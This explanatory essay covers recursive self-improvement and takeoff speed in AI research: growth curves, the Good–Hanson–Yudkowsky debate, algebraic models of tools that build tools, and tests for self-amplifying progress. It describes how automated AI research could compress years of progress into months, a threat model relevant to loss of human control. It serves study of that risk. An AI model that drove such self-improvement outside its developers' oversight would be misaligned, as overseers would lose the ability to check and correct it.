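# Can AI capability compound through tools that build better tools, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

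## What it means for tools to compound

Tools compound when people use one tool to build a better one, use that to build another, and keep the gains from every step. This matters for AI because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. If the gains compound strongly enough, AI could go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it in a short time. The speed of that transition is usually called "takeoff speed". If the gains don't compound that strongly, the same tools will only make AI researchers more productive, though perhaps a lot more. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI, warned that automating AI research could squeeze years of progress into months or less, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

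### Levels, multipliers and the effort budget

Suppose a researcher has 500 experiment logs to summarise. She can summarise 20 a day by hand, or 60 with a script that extracts the important numbers. But the logs come in many formats and each format needs its own script, so she writes a program that generates the script from a sample log. Then she asks an AI system to improve that program.

This chain has four levels. Summarising the logs is level 1, the final work. Writing scripts to help with that work is level 2, writing the script generator is level 3, and the AI system's work on the generator is level 4. A level's multiplier is the factor by which work there raises the output of the level below it. The script took the researcher from 20 logs a day to 60, so level 2 has a multiplier of 3. If the generator lets her produce scripts three times as fast, level 3 also has a multiplier of 3,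 and if the AI system makes the generator three times as good, so does level 4.

She might not summarise logs 27 times as fast, even though these factors multiply to 27. Three times as many scripts are worth three times as much only if there are enough odd formats left for them to handle.

Building tools also takes effort. The effort budget, T, is the total work available for the whole chain, measured for example in researcher-months. Time spent on the generator comes out of the same budget as time spent on the logs. The whole job takes 25 working days by hand, so a generator that takes six weeks to write loses time however good it is. With 50,000 logs, the same generator could easily save more time than it took to write.

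AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, has the same kind of chain, with two extra ingredients. One is compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems. The other is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields, which rises as methods improve. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, a result that took 900 chips one year would take about 300 the next year and 100 the year after.

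This chain can form a loop, because level 1 produces a better AI system, which is also a tool for the levels above. The loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then do the next round of improving, is called recursive self-improvement. Writers differ on how much the term should cover. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits him with a fairly strict meaning, in which a system has to get better at improving and not only better at its tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord is much more permissive in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), counting cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. An advantage of the permissive meaning is that people can agree recursive self-improvement is happening without agreeing that it will lead to much.

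### Three shapes of growth

Suppose an AI system's capability takes 18 months to double from 1 to 2 on some agreed scale. The time each later doubling takes depends on the shape of the growth.

| Capability rises | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| from 2 to 4 | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| from 4 to 8 | 72 months | 18 months | 4.5 months |
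| from 8 to 16 | 144 months | 18 months | 2.25 months |
| from 1 to 16 in all | 270 months | 72 months | 33.75 months |

Linear growth adds the same amount every month, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every month, so doubling times stay the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity, so doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 and so on, which never exceeds 36 months. The formula therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 36 months and reaches infinity at month 36.

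All three shapes come out of one equation, which Ord takes as the standard starting point:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k is a constant, and p sets how strongly current capability affects further growth. With p = 0, capability does not affect its own growth, which is linear. With p = 1, growth is exponential. Any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, and the hyperbolic column in the table uses p = 2. Hyperbolic growth need not be quick. With p = 1.1 and the same first doubling of 18 months, the formula reaches infinity only after about 22 years.

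Exponential growth accelerates in the sense that the amount added each year keeps getting bigger, but the percentage rate stays the same. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year for over a decade, and another decade of tripling would continue that trend. Self-sustaining acceleration is the stronger claim that the doubling times of AI progress keep getting shorter without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Of the three shapes in the table, only the hyperbolic one fits that claim.

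Even researchers use the terms loosely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", but describes the result as exponential growth. If each round brings a bigger percentage gain in less time, the growth is faster than exponential.

Growth can also fall between exponential and hyperbolic. Ord points out that if growth follows A log(A), where the logarithm rises very slowly as A rises, doubling times keep shrinking but the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. This is because the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series whose sum has no upper limit. Such growth would still be self-sustaining acceleration, but gentler than hyperbolic growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity. A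 real process runs into some limit first, and a formula that goes to infinity is still useful if it fits a good stretch of the curve before then.

A system that works on itself can produce any of these shapes. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the work it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works out what happens once the system supplies all of the effort itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it falls as intelligence rises, progress runs away towards infinity. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels out the added ability and progress is linear, so an AI system could do all of its own research without progress accelerating.

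### Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He judged it more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century.

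The date was wrong, but that does little damage to the argument. The word "unquestionably" is a bigger problem, because Good's premises show that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long it would take. Suppose the first machine's successor is 1% more capable, the next generation adds 0.5%, the one after that 0.25%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, just as Good said, but the line never gets more than about 2% above where it started. Good did have a view on the size of the steps, but it was a guess with no calculation behind it. Good considered it fairly probable that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

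In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson put a similar idea in terms of tools, in a blog post that opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has picked out a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it wants to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the important improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it will enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

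The UberTool story involves no superhuman intelligence. The staff are as clever at the end as at the beginning, so the question is whether better tools alone can sustain the growth. The amount of effort the company can put in is also roughly fixed, because it earns nothing before the final burst except from an occasional patent. Hanson was sceptical, arguing that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly.

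Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in that debate, argued in a comment on one of Hanson's later posts that much depended on "recursivity". By this he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term. This small exchange already contains much of the later disagreement. Hanson saw an AI that improves itself as one more team with good tools, while Yudkowsky thought that feeding the output straight back into the system doing the work made it a different kind of process.

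Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a system gets back when it puts its thinking into getting better algorithms or more and faster hardware. His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. When k is below 1, the reaction levels off. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, which was enough for the neutron count to double every two minutes until the team shut it down.

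Yudkowsky sketched three futures for different values of k. With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", where even millions of brilliant machines get only slightly more done than one. With k a little above 1, there is "intelligence combustion", where AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and people have some time to react. With k far above 1 and quick returns, there is the intelligence explosion. The comparison with a reactor has limits, as Yudkowsky warned. In a reactor with a constant k above 1, the reaction grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Hyperbolic growth would require k to keep rising or the time between neutron generations to keep falling.

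The hyperbolic column in the table is Yudkowsky's example. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, and the researchers are then replaced by programs running on those chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on, with the infinite series adding up to 36 months. Yudkowsky offered this only as a hint that research should go considerably faster once researchers can use their results to speed themselves up, not as a forecast.

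The example assumes, without saying so, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Chipmakers have in fact needed more and more research to keep chips improving, as Yudkowsky mentions elsewhere in the same report. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Researchers who are twice as fast then need 13.5 months for the second doubling instead of 9, and about 10 for the third. The series still converges, but at 72 months. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and every doubling takes 18 months. If it takes more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

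### What would count as an answer

Whether AI tools compound strongly enough to change takeoff speed depends on a few separate questions, and the researcher with the logs is a useful test case for each.

Whether the gains at successive levels multiply depends on what is limiting the work. A better generator speeds up the summaries only if a lack of scripts was holding them back. If she now spends most of the day checking summaries for errors, improving the generator further barely speeds up level 1.

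The gains may shrink over time. The AI system's first pass might double the generator's speed, but by the tenth pass it might be finding improvements of only 2%.

The researcher's output doesn't increase the effort available to her. Summaries can't write scripts, so T stays the same unless someone pays for the summaries and she hires an assistant. Unlike most chains of tools, AI R&D could produce output that increases the effort available. Ord describes a model in which the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a method that halves the compute an AI researcher needs would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

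A single faster doubling doesn't show whether AI progress is speeding itself up or has had a one-off gain, because it looks the same in both cases. Suppose a company's capability used to double every 18 months, and the latest doubling took 9. If the next one takes 4.5 months, the company is following the hyperbolic column. If it takes 9 again, the company has had a one-off gain and is back to exponential growth at a faster rate. That gain is still a big deal, since three years at the new pace multiply capability by 16, compared with 4 at the old pace.

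The speed-up may also have come from another source, such as more chips or a burst of hiring. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, addresses this problem with a number closely related to Yudkowsky's k. It compares how much a gain in AI capability adds to later research productivity with how much harder research becomes as capability advances. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away. In the simplest version of the model, adding compute or researchers speeds up progress without changing this number. A well-funded laboratory can therefore progress very fast while below the threshold, and another can cross it but show nothing unusual for a while because the amplification starts slowly. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification,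 and that one has to estimate both the productivity gain and the added difficulty over several development cycles.

Figures for how much of the work AI does have the same weakness. The September 2026 warning cited data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Stan also reports that the share of R&D work AI did under only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Such fast changes make the loop much more plausible than it was in 2008, but the figures don't measure how long the next generation of AI systems will take to build. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even a large improvement in one generation needn't shorten the time it takes to build the next, because the cost of validating new systems may rise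 with their capability.

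## A simple model of tools built on tools

Some school algebra shows how much a chain of tools could achieve if every level kept multiplying the output of the level below. Suppose a researcher divides an effort budget of T months among n levels, with x₁ months for the final work at level 1, x₂ months at level 2, and so on. Suppose also that x months of effort at any level multiply the output of the level below by cx, where c is a constant. With c = 1 per month, two months on a tool double the output of the level below and four months quadruple it. Level 1 has nothing below it, so cx₁ is just the amount of final work she could do by hand. Total output is then a product:

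output = cx₁ × cx₂ × ... × cxₙ, where x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ = T

The model assumes that the gains always multiply, that there is always another level to build, and that the multipliers don't shrink as the easy improvements run out. These assumptions are generous, so the result is closer to a best case than a forecast.

### Dividing the effort

In this example, the researcher with the logs has 12 months, and c = 1. She summarises 20 logs a day by hand, or about 400 a month, and 400 logs count as one unit of output. Without tools, she produces 12 units in the year, or 4,800 summarised logs.

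If she spends one month on scripts and 11 on summaries, she gets 1 × 11 = 11 units. That is slightly worse than having no scripts, because she loses a month of summaries for a multiplier of only 1. Two months on scripts give 2 × 10 = 20 units, four give 4 × 8 = 32, and six give 6 × 6 = 36. After that the total falls, since eight months on scripts leave only four for summaries and give 8 × 4 = 32.

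The even split wins for a simple reason. If two levels share S months, and one gets d months more than half while the other gets d months less, their product is

(S/2 + d)(S/2 − d) = S²/4 − d²

which is largest when d is zero. The same step works on any pair of levels in a longer chain. If one level has two months and another has six, their product is 12. Giving each of them four months raises it to 16, and the other levels stay as they were. Evening out any unequal pair improves the plan, so in the best plan every level gets the same effort, T/n. (Mathematicians call the general result the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.) The most that n levels can produce is therefore

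(cT/n)ⁿ

In this model, an even split of her months is best even when one level is more productive than the others. If c is 5 at one level and 1 at the rest, total output is five times what it would be if c were 1 at every level. That is true however she divides her months, so the best split doesn't change.

The split does change if effort at one level has stronger returns than effort at another. If one level's multiplier rises with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples it, that level should get twice as many months as each of the others. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes a related problem, in which an AI project invests in hardware, which it can buy, and software, which it can best design for itself. If output is the hardware investment raised to the power α, times the software investment raised to the power β, then hardware's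 best share is α/(α + β), which is half when the powers are equal.

### How many levels to build

With 12 months and c = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Levels | Months at each level | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 79.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |

Four levels are best, giving her 32,400 summaries instead of 4,800. Adding a level adds another factor to the product but makes every factor smaller, because the same 12 months are split among more levels. With twelve levels, every factor is 1, and she produces only as many summaries in a year as she could have written by hand in a month.

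To find the best depth for any budget, write y for the multiplier at each level. Since y = cT/n, the number of levels is cT/y, and output is

yⁿ = (y^(1/y))^(cT)

The budget appears only in the outer power, so the best plan is the one that makes y^(1/y) as large as possible. For y = 2 it is 1.414, for 2.5 it is 1.4427, for 3 it is 1.4422, and for 4 it is back to 1.414. The peak is therefore somewhere between 2.5 and 3. Calculus puts it at e, the base of natural logarithms, which is about 2.718. (The logarithm of y^(1/y) is (ln y)/y, and its slope is zero when ln y = 1.) Each level should therefore get about e/c months, the best number of levels is about cT/e, and the best output is about

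e^(cT/e)

For T = 12, this gives 4.4 levels and an output of 82.6. She can't build 0.4 of a level, so her highest possible output is 81.

With 24 months, the best plan has nine levels and output is about 6,800. That is close to the square of 81, the output with 12 months, so doubling the budget roughly squares the output. With 36 months, the best plan has 13 levels and output is about 560,000. When c = 1, output doubles for every 1.9 months she adds to the budget, and the best plan gains a level about every 2.7 months.

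The less time a researcher has, the less tool-building is worthwhile. A second level is worth adding only if she has more than four months, so with three months she should just do the work. A third level is worth adding only above 6.75 months, a fourth above about 9.5 and a fifth above about 12.2, so five levels are slightly worse than four in a 12-month plan.

The value of c matters as much as the budget, because only their product appears in the formula. Suppose effort is half as productive at every level, so that c = 0.5. In 12 months she would then produce 6 units by hand and 9 with the best plan, which has only two levels. Using tools would multiply her output by 1.5, compared with nearly 7 before. With c = 0.25, tools don't help her.

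The exponential result also depends on adding levels as the budget grows. If only three levels are possible, output is (cT/3)³, and doubling the budget multiplies output by eight. With c = 1, that gives 64 units in 12 months, 512 in 24 and 4,096 in 48. A researcher who could keep adding levels would build 18 in 48 months and produce about 46 million units. A few levels can make someone much more productive, but exponential growth needs an endless supply of new levels, each as useful as the last.

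The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (2003) made a three-level version of this argument in words in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*. He called an organisation's main business "A", improving how it does that business "B", and improving how it improves "C". Investing in C improves B, which in turn improves A, and Engelbart called the result "a kind of compound return". He added C because returns on further spending within B eventually fall.

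The product model has the same feature. The second month of work on a tool doubles its multiplier from 1 to 2, while the tenth month raises it from 9 to 10, a gain of only 11%. By then it would be better to put the time into another level.

*The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, a summary of Engelbart's idea by the institute that carries on his work, goes further and describes C as the way to move an organisation from incremental to exponential improvement. By the arithmetic above, three levels would give only cubic growth. But the summary also describes C as improving its own methods, so the chain need not stop at three. Growth could then be exponential if each further round of this self-improvement brought as large a gain as the one before, which would be hard for an organisation to sustain.

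### Tools with a fixed price

In the product model, half a month of work on a tool gives a multiplier of one half, so the tool makes the work slower. This is odd, because anyone with such a tool would not use it.

An obvious fix is to give tools a multiplier of 1 + cx, so that a little work brings a little gain. But then adding more levels always increases output. With 12 months and c = 1, the researcher gets about 198 units from four levels and about 2,460 from twelve. With thousands of levels, output approaches e¹¹, or about 60,000. Output still grows exponentially with effort, but the plan is absurd, because she would have to make thousands of tools in a few hours or minutes each, all for tiny gains. Real tools take some minimum amount of work, because someone has to understand the job, test the tool and learn to use it.

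So suppose instead that each level of tools costs a fixed time s and multiplies final output by m. Building k levels uses up ks months and leaves T − ks for the final work:

output = mᵏ(T − ks)

*Toy problem*, a forum post from about July 2014, describes this version with s equal to one day. Someone has N days and can spend each one either multiplying production capacity by a factor F or using the current capacity to produce something. In an easier version, a day of building adds one unit to capacity instead of multiplying it. Building for T of the N days then yields T(N − T), and the best plan is to build for the first half and produce for the second. This is the two-level case of the product model.

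In both versions of the forum problem, all the building should come before any of the producing. If a day of producing comes just before a day of building, swapping them lets the production happen with better tools and changes nothing else. One commenter pointed out that control theorists call this a "bang-bang" solution, as when someone turns a knob all the way in one direction for a while and then all the way in the other.

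The remaining decision is when to switch. Suppose the researcher has R months left. If she starts on the final work now, she gets R months of output at her present productivity. If she builds one more tool first, she gets R − s months at m times that productivity. The tool is worth building if m(R − s) is greater than R, which rearranges to

(R − s)(m − 1)/s > 1

The programmer Austin (2010) gave almost the same rule in *How do you balance Immediate and Meta?*, four years before the forum post. Austin divides work into "Immediate", which gets the job done, and "Meta", which improves how people do it. The return on a piece of Meta work is roughly the Immediate time it will affect, multiplied by the improvement and divided by the effort the Meta work takes. This formula is the same as the left-hand side above if the time is what remains once the tool exists and the improvement is the gain over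 the old way of working.

By calculus, output is highest when the researcher leaves s/ln m for the final work, which matches the forum post's answer of 1/ln F days. If each tool takes a month and doubles output, that is 1.44 months. She can only build whole tools, so her best plans for a 12-month budget are to build ten and leave two months, or build eleven and leave one. Both produce 2,048 units, compared with 12 without tools. With 24 months, she could build 22 tools and produce about 8.4 million units.

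These numbers depend heavily on m. With 12 months and one month per tool, the results are:

| Each tool multiplies output by | Best number of tools | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 or 2 | 12.1 |
| 1.2 | 6 or 7 | 17.9 |
| 1.5 | 9 or 10 | 115 |
| 2 | 10 or 11 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 11 | 177,147 |

A year of compounding tools that each take a month to build and make her 10% faster gets her less than 1% more output than working by hand, even though most people would consider each one a good tool. *Toy problem* has a more extreme case, in which each day of building raises capacity by 1% and there are 100 days. The best plan is never to build anything, because the formula gives an optimal period of final work slightly longer than 100 days. Whether a typical multiplier is 1.2 or 2 matters a great deal in this model, since 1.2 produces a pleasant productivity gain and 2 produces a 170-fold one.

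### Why the payoff comes late

In both models, the time for final work stays about the same however much total time is available. In the product model with c = 1, final work takes about 2.7 months, which is roughly a quarter of a one-year budget but less than 5% of a five-year one. Tool-building takes the rest. *Toy problem* suggests spending 80% to 90% of the time on building in most scenarios, which fits the 12-month case with doubling tools but isn't a general rule. With 100 days, the share is nearly 99% if a tool doubles output every day, and zero if tools add only 1%.

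The highest level also has to come first, since a tool can only help with work done after it exists. The researcher with the four-level plan therefore spends nine months without summarising a single log.

That makes the best plan fragile. In the table below, each tool takes a month and doubles output. The researcher plans for 12 months, but her funder may stop the project early.

| Tools she builds first | Output after 12 months | Output if the project stops after 10 months | Output if it stops after 6 months |
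|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 128 | 96 | 32 |
| 6 | 384 | 256 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 512 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |

Risk doesn't necessarily change which plan is best on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that her funder cancels the project, and she keeps whatever she has already produced. Building ten tools still gives the highest average output, about 610 units, but there is a 69% chance that the project ends before she produces anything. If she has to show her funder some results, she would be sensible to build fewer tools than the formula gives.

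Commenters on *Toy problem* thought of other ways to lose the payoff. A new technology may make the accumulated capacity obsolete, or an enemy who started producing sooner may conquer it. Several recognised the problem from strategy games, where players choose between developing their cities and raising armies without knowing when the game will end. One admitted to building up capacity for too long and being unprepared for an attack. Another suggested discounting future output to allow for the uncertain ending.

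An earlier forum post, *The Math of When to Self-Improve*, takes the discounting approach. It treats a software developer as an asset that generates income, and compares writing software for sale now with improving the developer's tools first. In the post's example, work on tools raises earning power by 50% a year. Suppose the developer could earn $100,000 a year and discounts future income at 5%. An income of $100,000 a year forever is worth about $2 million today, so a year spent raising it by half adds about $1 million. That is about ten times the $100,000 the developer would earn by writing software that year.

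But the comparison comes out the same way every year, so a developer who follows it never writes any software for sale and never earns anything. The fixed deadline in the forum problem prevents this, because eventually too little time is left for another tool to make up for the time spent building it. Without a deadline, something else has to make the developer stop building tools, such as each new tool bringing a smaller gain than the last.

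Commenters on that post criticized its assumption of smooth, predictable growth. One joked that it required immortal programmers and spherical cows. Another wrote that most companies want an improvement to pay for itself within three to five years because they know how uncertain the later gains are. Months later, the post's author no longer considered pure self-improvement a good use of time for someone who could spend a decent part of the day on worthwhile projects.

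Austin's essay gives a more practical reason not to start with tools. A new company doesn't yet know its market, so it may build tools for the wrong job. Investing in tools starts to make sense once the company has raised money and can plan further ahead. One reader guessed that the best plan would start with Immediate work, move towards something like 98% Meta, then return to all Immediate work if the end was in sight. The algebra supports the return to Immediate work at the end but not the Immediate work at the start, because the researcher in the fixed-price model knows from the start which tools will help and never has to support herself.

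### Exponential growth without a blow-up

In both models, adding a fixed amount of effort multiplies output by a fixed factor. In the product model with c = 1, one researcher adds one month of effort to the budget every month, which raises the best achievable output by about 44%. That output doubles every 1.9 months, whether it starts at 100 or 100 million. This growth is exponential and very fast, but output never reaches infinity at a finite date.

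The product model compares separate plans. A researcher with 24 months would build different tools from one with 12, and neither would produce any output for most of that time. The model in which each tool takes a fixed time to build is easier to follow month by month. If each tool takes a month and doubles output, a researcher who only builds tools is twice as productive after one month, four times after two and eight times after three.

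The chain doesn't have self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. The outside input here is the researcher's time, and if she works steadily, the growth rate stays the same however good her tools get. In the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, this corresponds to p = 1. Hiring a second researcher would cut the doubling time to about 0.94 months, but it would then stay constant unless more researchers joined.

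The fixed-price model grows steadily because it assumes that every tool takes the same time to build, even though the researcher builds the tenth with the help of the first nine. That assumption is reasonable if later tools are harder to build and the added difficulty exactly cancels the help, as in the version of Yudkowsky's chip example where every doubling takes 18 months. If the help outweighed the added difficulty, doubling times would shrink in this model too.

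The product model avoids a blow-up for a different reason. Its tools speed up the making of other tools, but only at lower levels. The level 4 tool improves the work at level 3, which improves the work at level 2, but nothing at level 1 speeds up the work at level 4. If the final output could fund more effort or do some of the tool-building, the doubling time would no longer have to stay constant.

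## What happens when the multipliers are not constant

Both models so far assume that the tenth tool can help as much as the first. If the gains shrink, growth may only slow down or may stop being exponential, depending on where they shrink.

### Diminishing returns on each tool

In the product model, four months of work on a tool give twice the multiplier of two months. Suppose instead that x months give a multiplier of cx^a, with a between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and a = 1/2, one month gives a multiplier of 1, four months give 2 and nine months give 3.

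Each level now multiplies output by cx^a and takes x months, so the researcher should choose x to make ln(cx^a)/x, the logarithmic gain per month, as large as possible. Calculus puts the best multiplier at e^a, which takes e/c^(1/a) months to reach. Over a long project, output then grows roughly like

e^(a c^(1/a) T/e)

Growth is still exponential, because she can stop work on a tool once further improvement gets slow and start on the next level. With c = 1 and a = 1/2, each level of tools takes about 2.7 months, as before, but multiplies output by 1.65 instead of 2.72. The doubling time rises from 1.9 months to 3.8.

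Her 12-month plan produces much less, though. If summarising logs still has constant returns, her best split is six months on summarising and three months on each of two levels of tools, which gives 6 × √3 × √3 = 18 units instead of 81. Halving c also doubles the doubling time in the original model but quadruples it when a = 1/2, to about 15 months.

### A limited number of levels

If the number of levels is limited to N, output grows only as T^N, as in the earlier three-level example. In that example, output doubles whenever the time budget T grows by 26%. Doubling the output reached after 12 months therefore takes another three months, while doubling the output reached after ten years takes another two and a half years.

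Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argue in *When Economic Growth is Less than Exponential* that growth theory pays too little attention to anything between exponential growth and stagnation. They propose paths along which the growth rate falls by a percentage proportional to its current level. The three-level chain follows one of these paths, with the percentage decline always a third of the growth rate. At 12 months, its output is growing by 25% a month, and that growth rate is falling by about 8% of its value a month.

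A limit on levels can be hard to detect in advance. Suppose ten levels are possible and c = 1. The limit makes no difference to any plan shorter than about 28 months, because the best plans of that length have ten levels or fewer. Someone who compared the best plans for 6, 12 and 24 months would see nearly perfect exponential growth. But at 96 months the ten-level plan produces 6.6 billion units, while a plan with no limit on levels produces about 2.2 quadrillion.

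### Levels that get weaker

Now suppose that new levels are always available but each is weaker than the one before. A month on level 2 is worth only q times a month on level 1, a month on level 3 is worth q² times as much, and so on, with q below 1. With the time split evenly among n levels, output is

(cT/n)ⁿ × q^(n(n−1)/2)

The penalty grows quickly with depth. Two levels cost one factor of q, three cost three factors, four cost six and five cost ten. The best number of levels therefore rises only with the logarithm of the budget, roughly as ln(cT)/ln(1/q). For very large budgets, the leading part of the growth law is

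e^((ln cT)²/(2 ln(1/q)))

which eventually outgrows every fixed power of T but falls behind every exponential.

The same law appears in the pantograph equation, y′(t) = b·y(qt), where a quantity's growth depends on its own size at an earlier time. With q = 1/2, growth in month 24 depends on the size in month 12. *Sufficient Conditions for Polynomial Asymptotic Behaviour of the Stochastic Pantograph Equation* (2016) describes the resulting bound as "neither polynomial nor exponential" and gives a fuller formula that replaces ln t with ln t − ln ln t. Such corrections matter for realistic budgets. With q = 1/2 and 96 months, the short formula gives 3.4 million units, but the researcher's best plan produces 5,184.

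The growth law that is faster in the long run can also take a long time to pull ahead. Levels that halve in strength must eventually beat a chain of three full-strength levels, but with c = 1 the researcher would need nearly 29 years to see it happen. Even a milder decline greatly reduces output. If each level is only 10% weaker than the last, her best 48-month plan produces about 88,000 units, compared with 46 million when the levels don't weaken.

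### Shrinking gains from tools with a fixed price

In the fixed-price model, suppose every tool takes a month, but the first raises output by 100% and each later tool adds half the percentage of the one before. The total multiplier is then 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × ⋯. *Decimal expansion of Product_{k>=1} (1 + 1/2^k)*, an entry in OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences, gives 2.3842 for the product of all the factors after the first. All the tools she could ever build therefore multiply her output by less than 4.77. Once she has the first few, her total output grows roughly linearly with the length of the project.

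The total multiplier can grow without limit even if each tool adds a smaller percentage than the last. If the tools add 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, the total multiplier after k tools is k + 1. This is the easier version of the forum problem, where output grows with the square of the time available. That is faster than linear growth but much slower than exponential growth.

The table compares these cases, using c = 1 and the best plan for each budget.

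| Assumption | Growth | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multipliers | Exponential | 81 | 6,800 | 46 million | 2.2 quadrillion |
| Diminishing returns on each tool (a = 1/2) | Exponential | 18 | 165 | 13,600 | 93 million |
| Only three levels | T³ | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Each level half as strong as the last | Between a power and an exponential | 18 | 72 | 512 | 5,184 |
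| Fixed-price tools adding 100%, 50%, 25%... | Linear | 34 | 85 | 194 | 418 |

The first year is a poor guide to the later ones. At 12 months, the tools with diminishing returns look worse than the fixed-price tools that are about to reach a ceiling. By 96 months, the tools with diminishing returns are ahead by a factor of more than 200,000. The long-run result depends on whether new levels keep becoming available with gains of about the same size.

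The last row shows that someone can keep improving their tools forever and still get very little from it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims.

### Losses between levels

The simplest reason a new level of tools may help less than expected is that the old tools don't fit the new work. The researcher's script generator is useful until someone changes how the logs are stored. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar problem with optimisations for language models. Many are specific to a hardware configuration or model size, so engineers have to keep producing new ones as the setup changes, but the gains within any setup are limited. This work can occupy a lot of people without adding a new level of tools.

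AI systems have a similar problem. Many AI agents save "skills", reusable procedures from earlier tasks. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) describes agents that copy a saved procedure too closely when the new task calls for something different. It proposes storing each skill with notes on when it applies, what could go wrong and how to recover. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a case study in which curated skills worked better than those the agents generated themselves. That is a bad sign for a chain in which AI systems must build each new level on their own.

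Upkeep can limit the number of tools even if they all fit. Suppose each tool takes one working day a month to maintain, and the researcher works 20 days a month. Once she has twenty tools, she spends all her time on maintenance and can't build another, unless the later tools also reduce the upkeep.

Errors can also reduce the multipliers. A mistake in the generator goes into every script it writes, and from there into thousands of summaries. But a constant loss doesn't by itself end exponential growth. If every level delivers only 80% of its multiplier, that is the same as lowering c from 1 to 0.8, and the doubling time rises from 1.9 months to about 2.4. In the fixed-price model, a tool that doubles output would still multiply it by 1.6, but a tool with a multiplier of 1.2 would fall to 0.96 and wouldn't be worth building. Losses that grow with depth are more serious, because they make each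 level weaker than the one before.

Part of the potential gain from a better AI system may never reach its successor, perhaps because the ideas fail evaluation or nobody integrates them. Burtsev's test for self-amplification counts only the share that gets through, called χ. It multiplies the potential gain by χ, divides by the rate at which research gets harder, and compares the result with a threshold of 1. If the potential gain is 3 and research gets harder at a rate of 2, the ratio is 1.5 when everything gets through, but it falls to 0.9 when only 60% does. High autonomy doesn't guarantee a high χ, since an autonomous system may produce work that fails its tests, while people who check and integrate AI contributions efficiently may lose very little.

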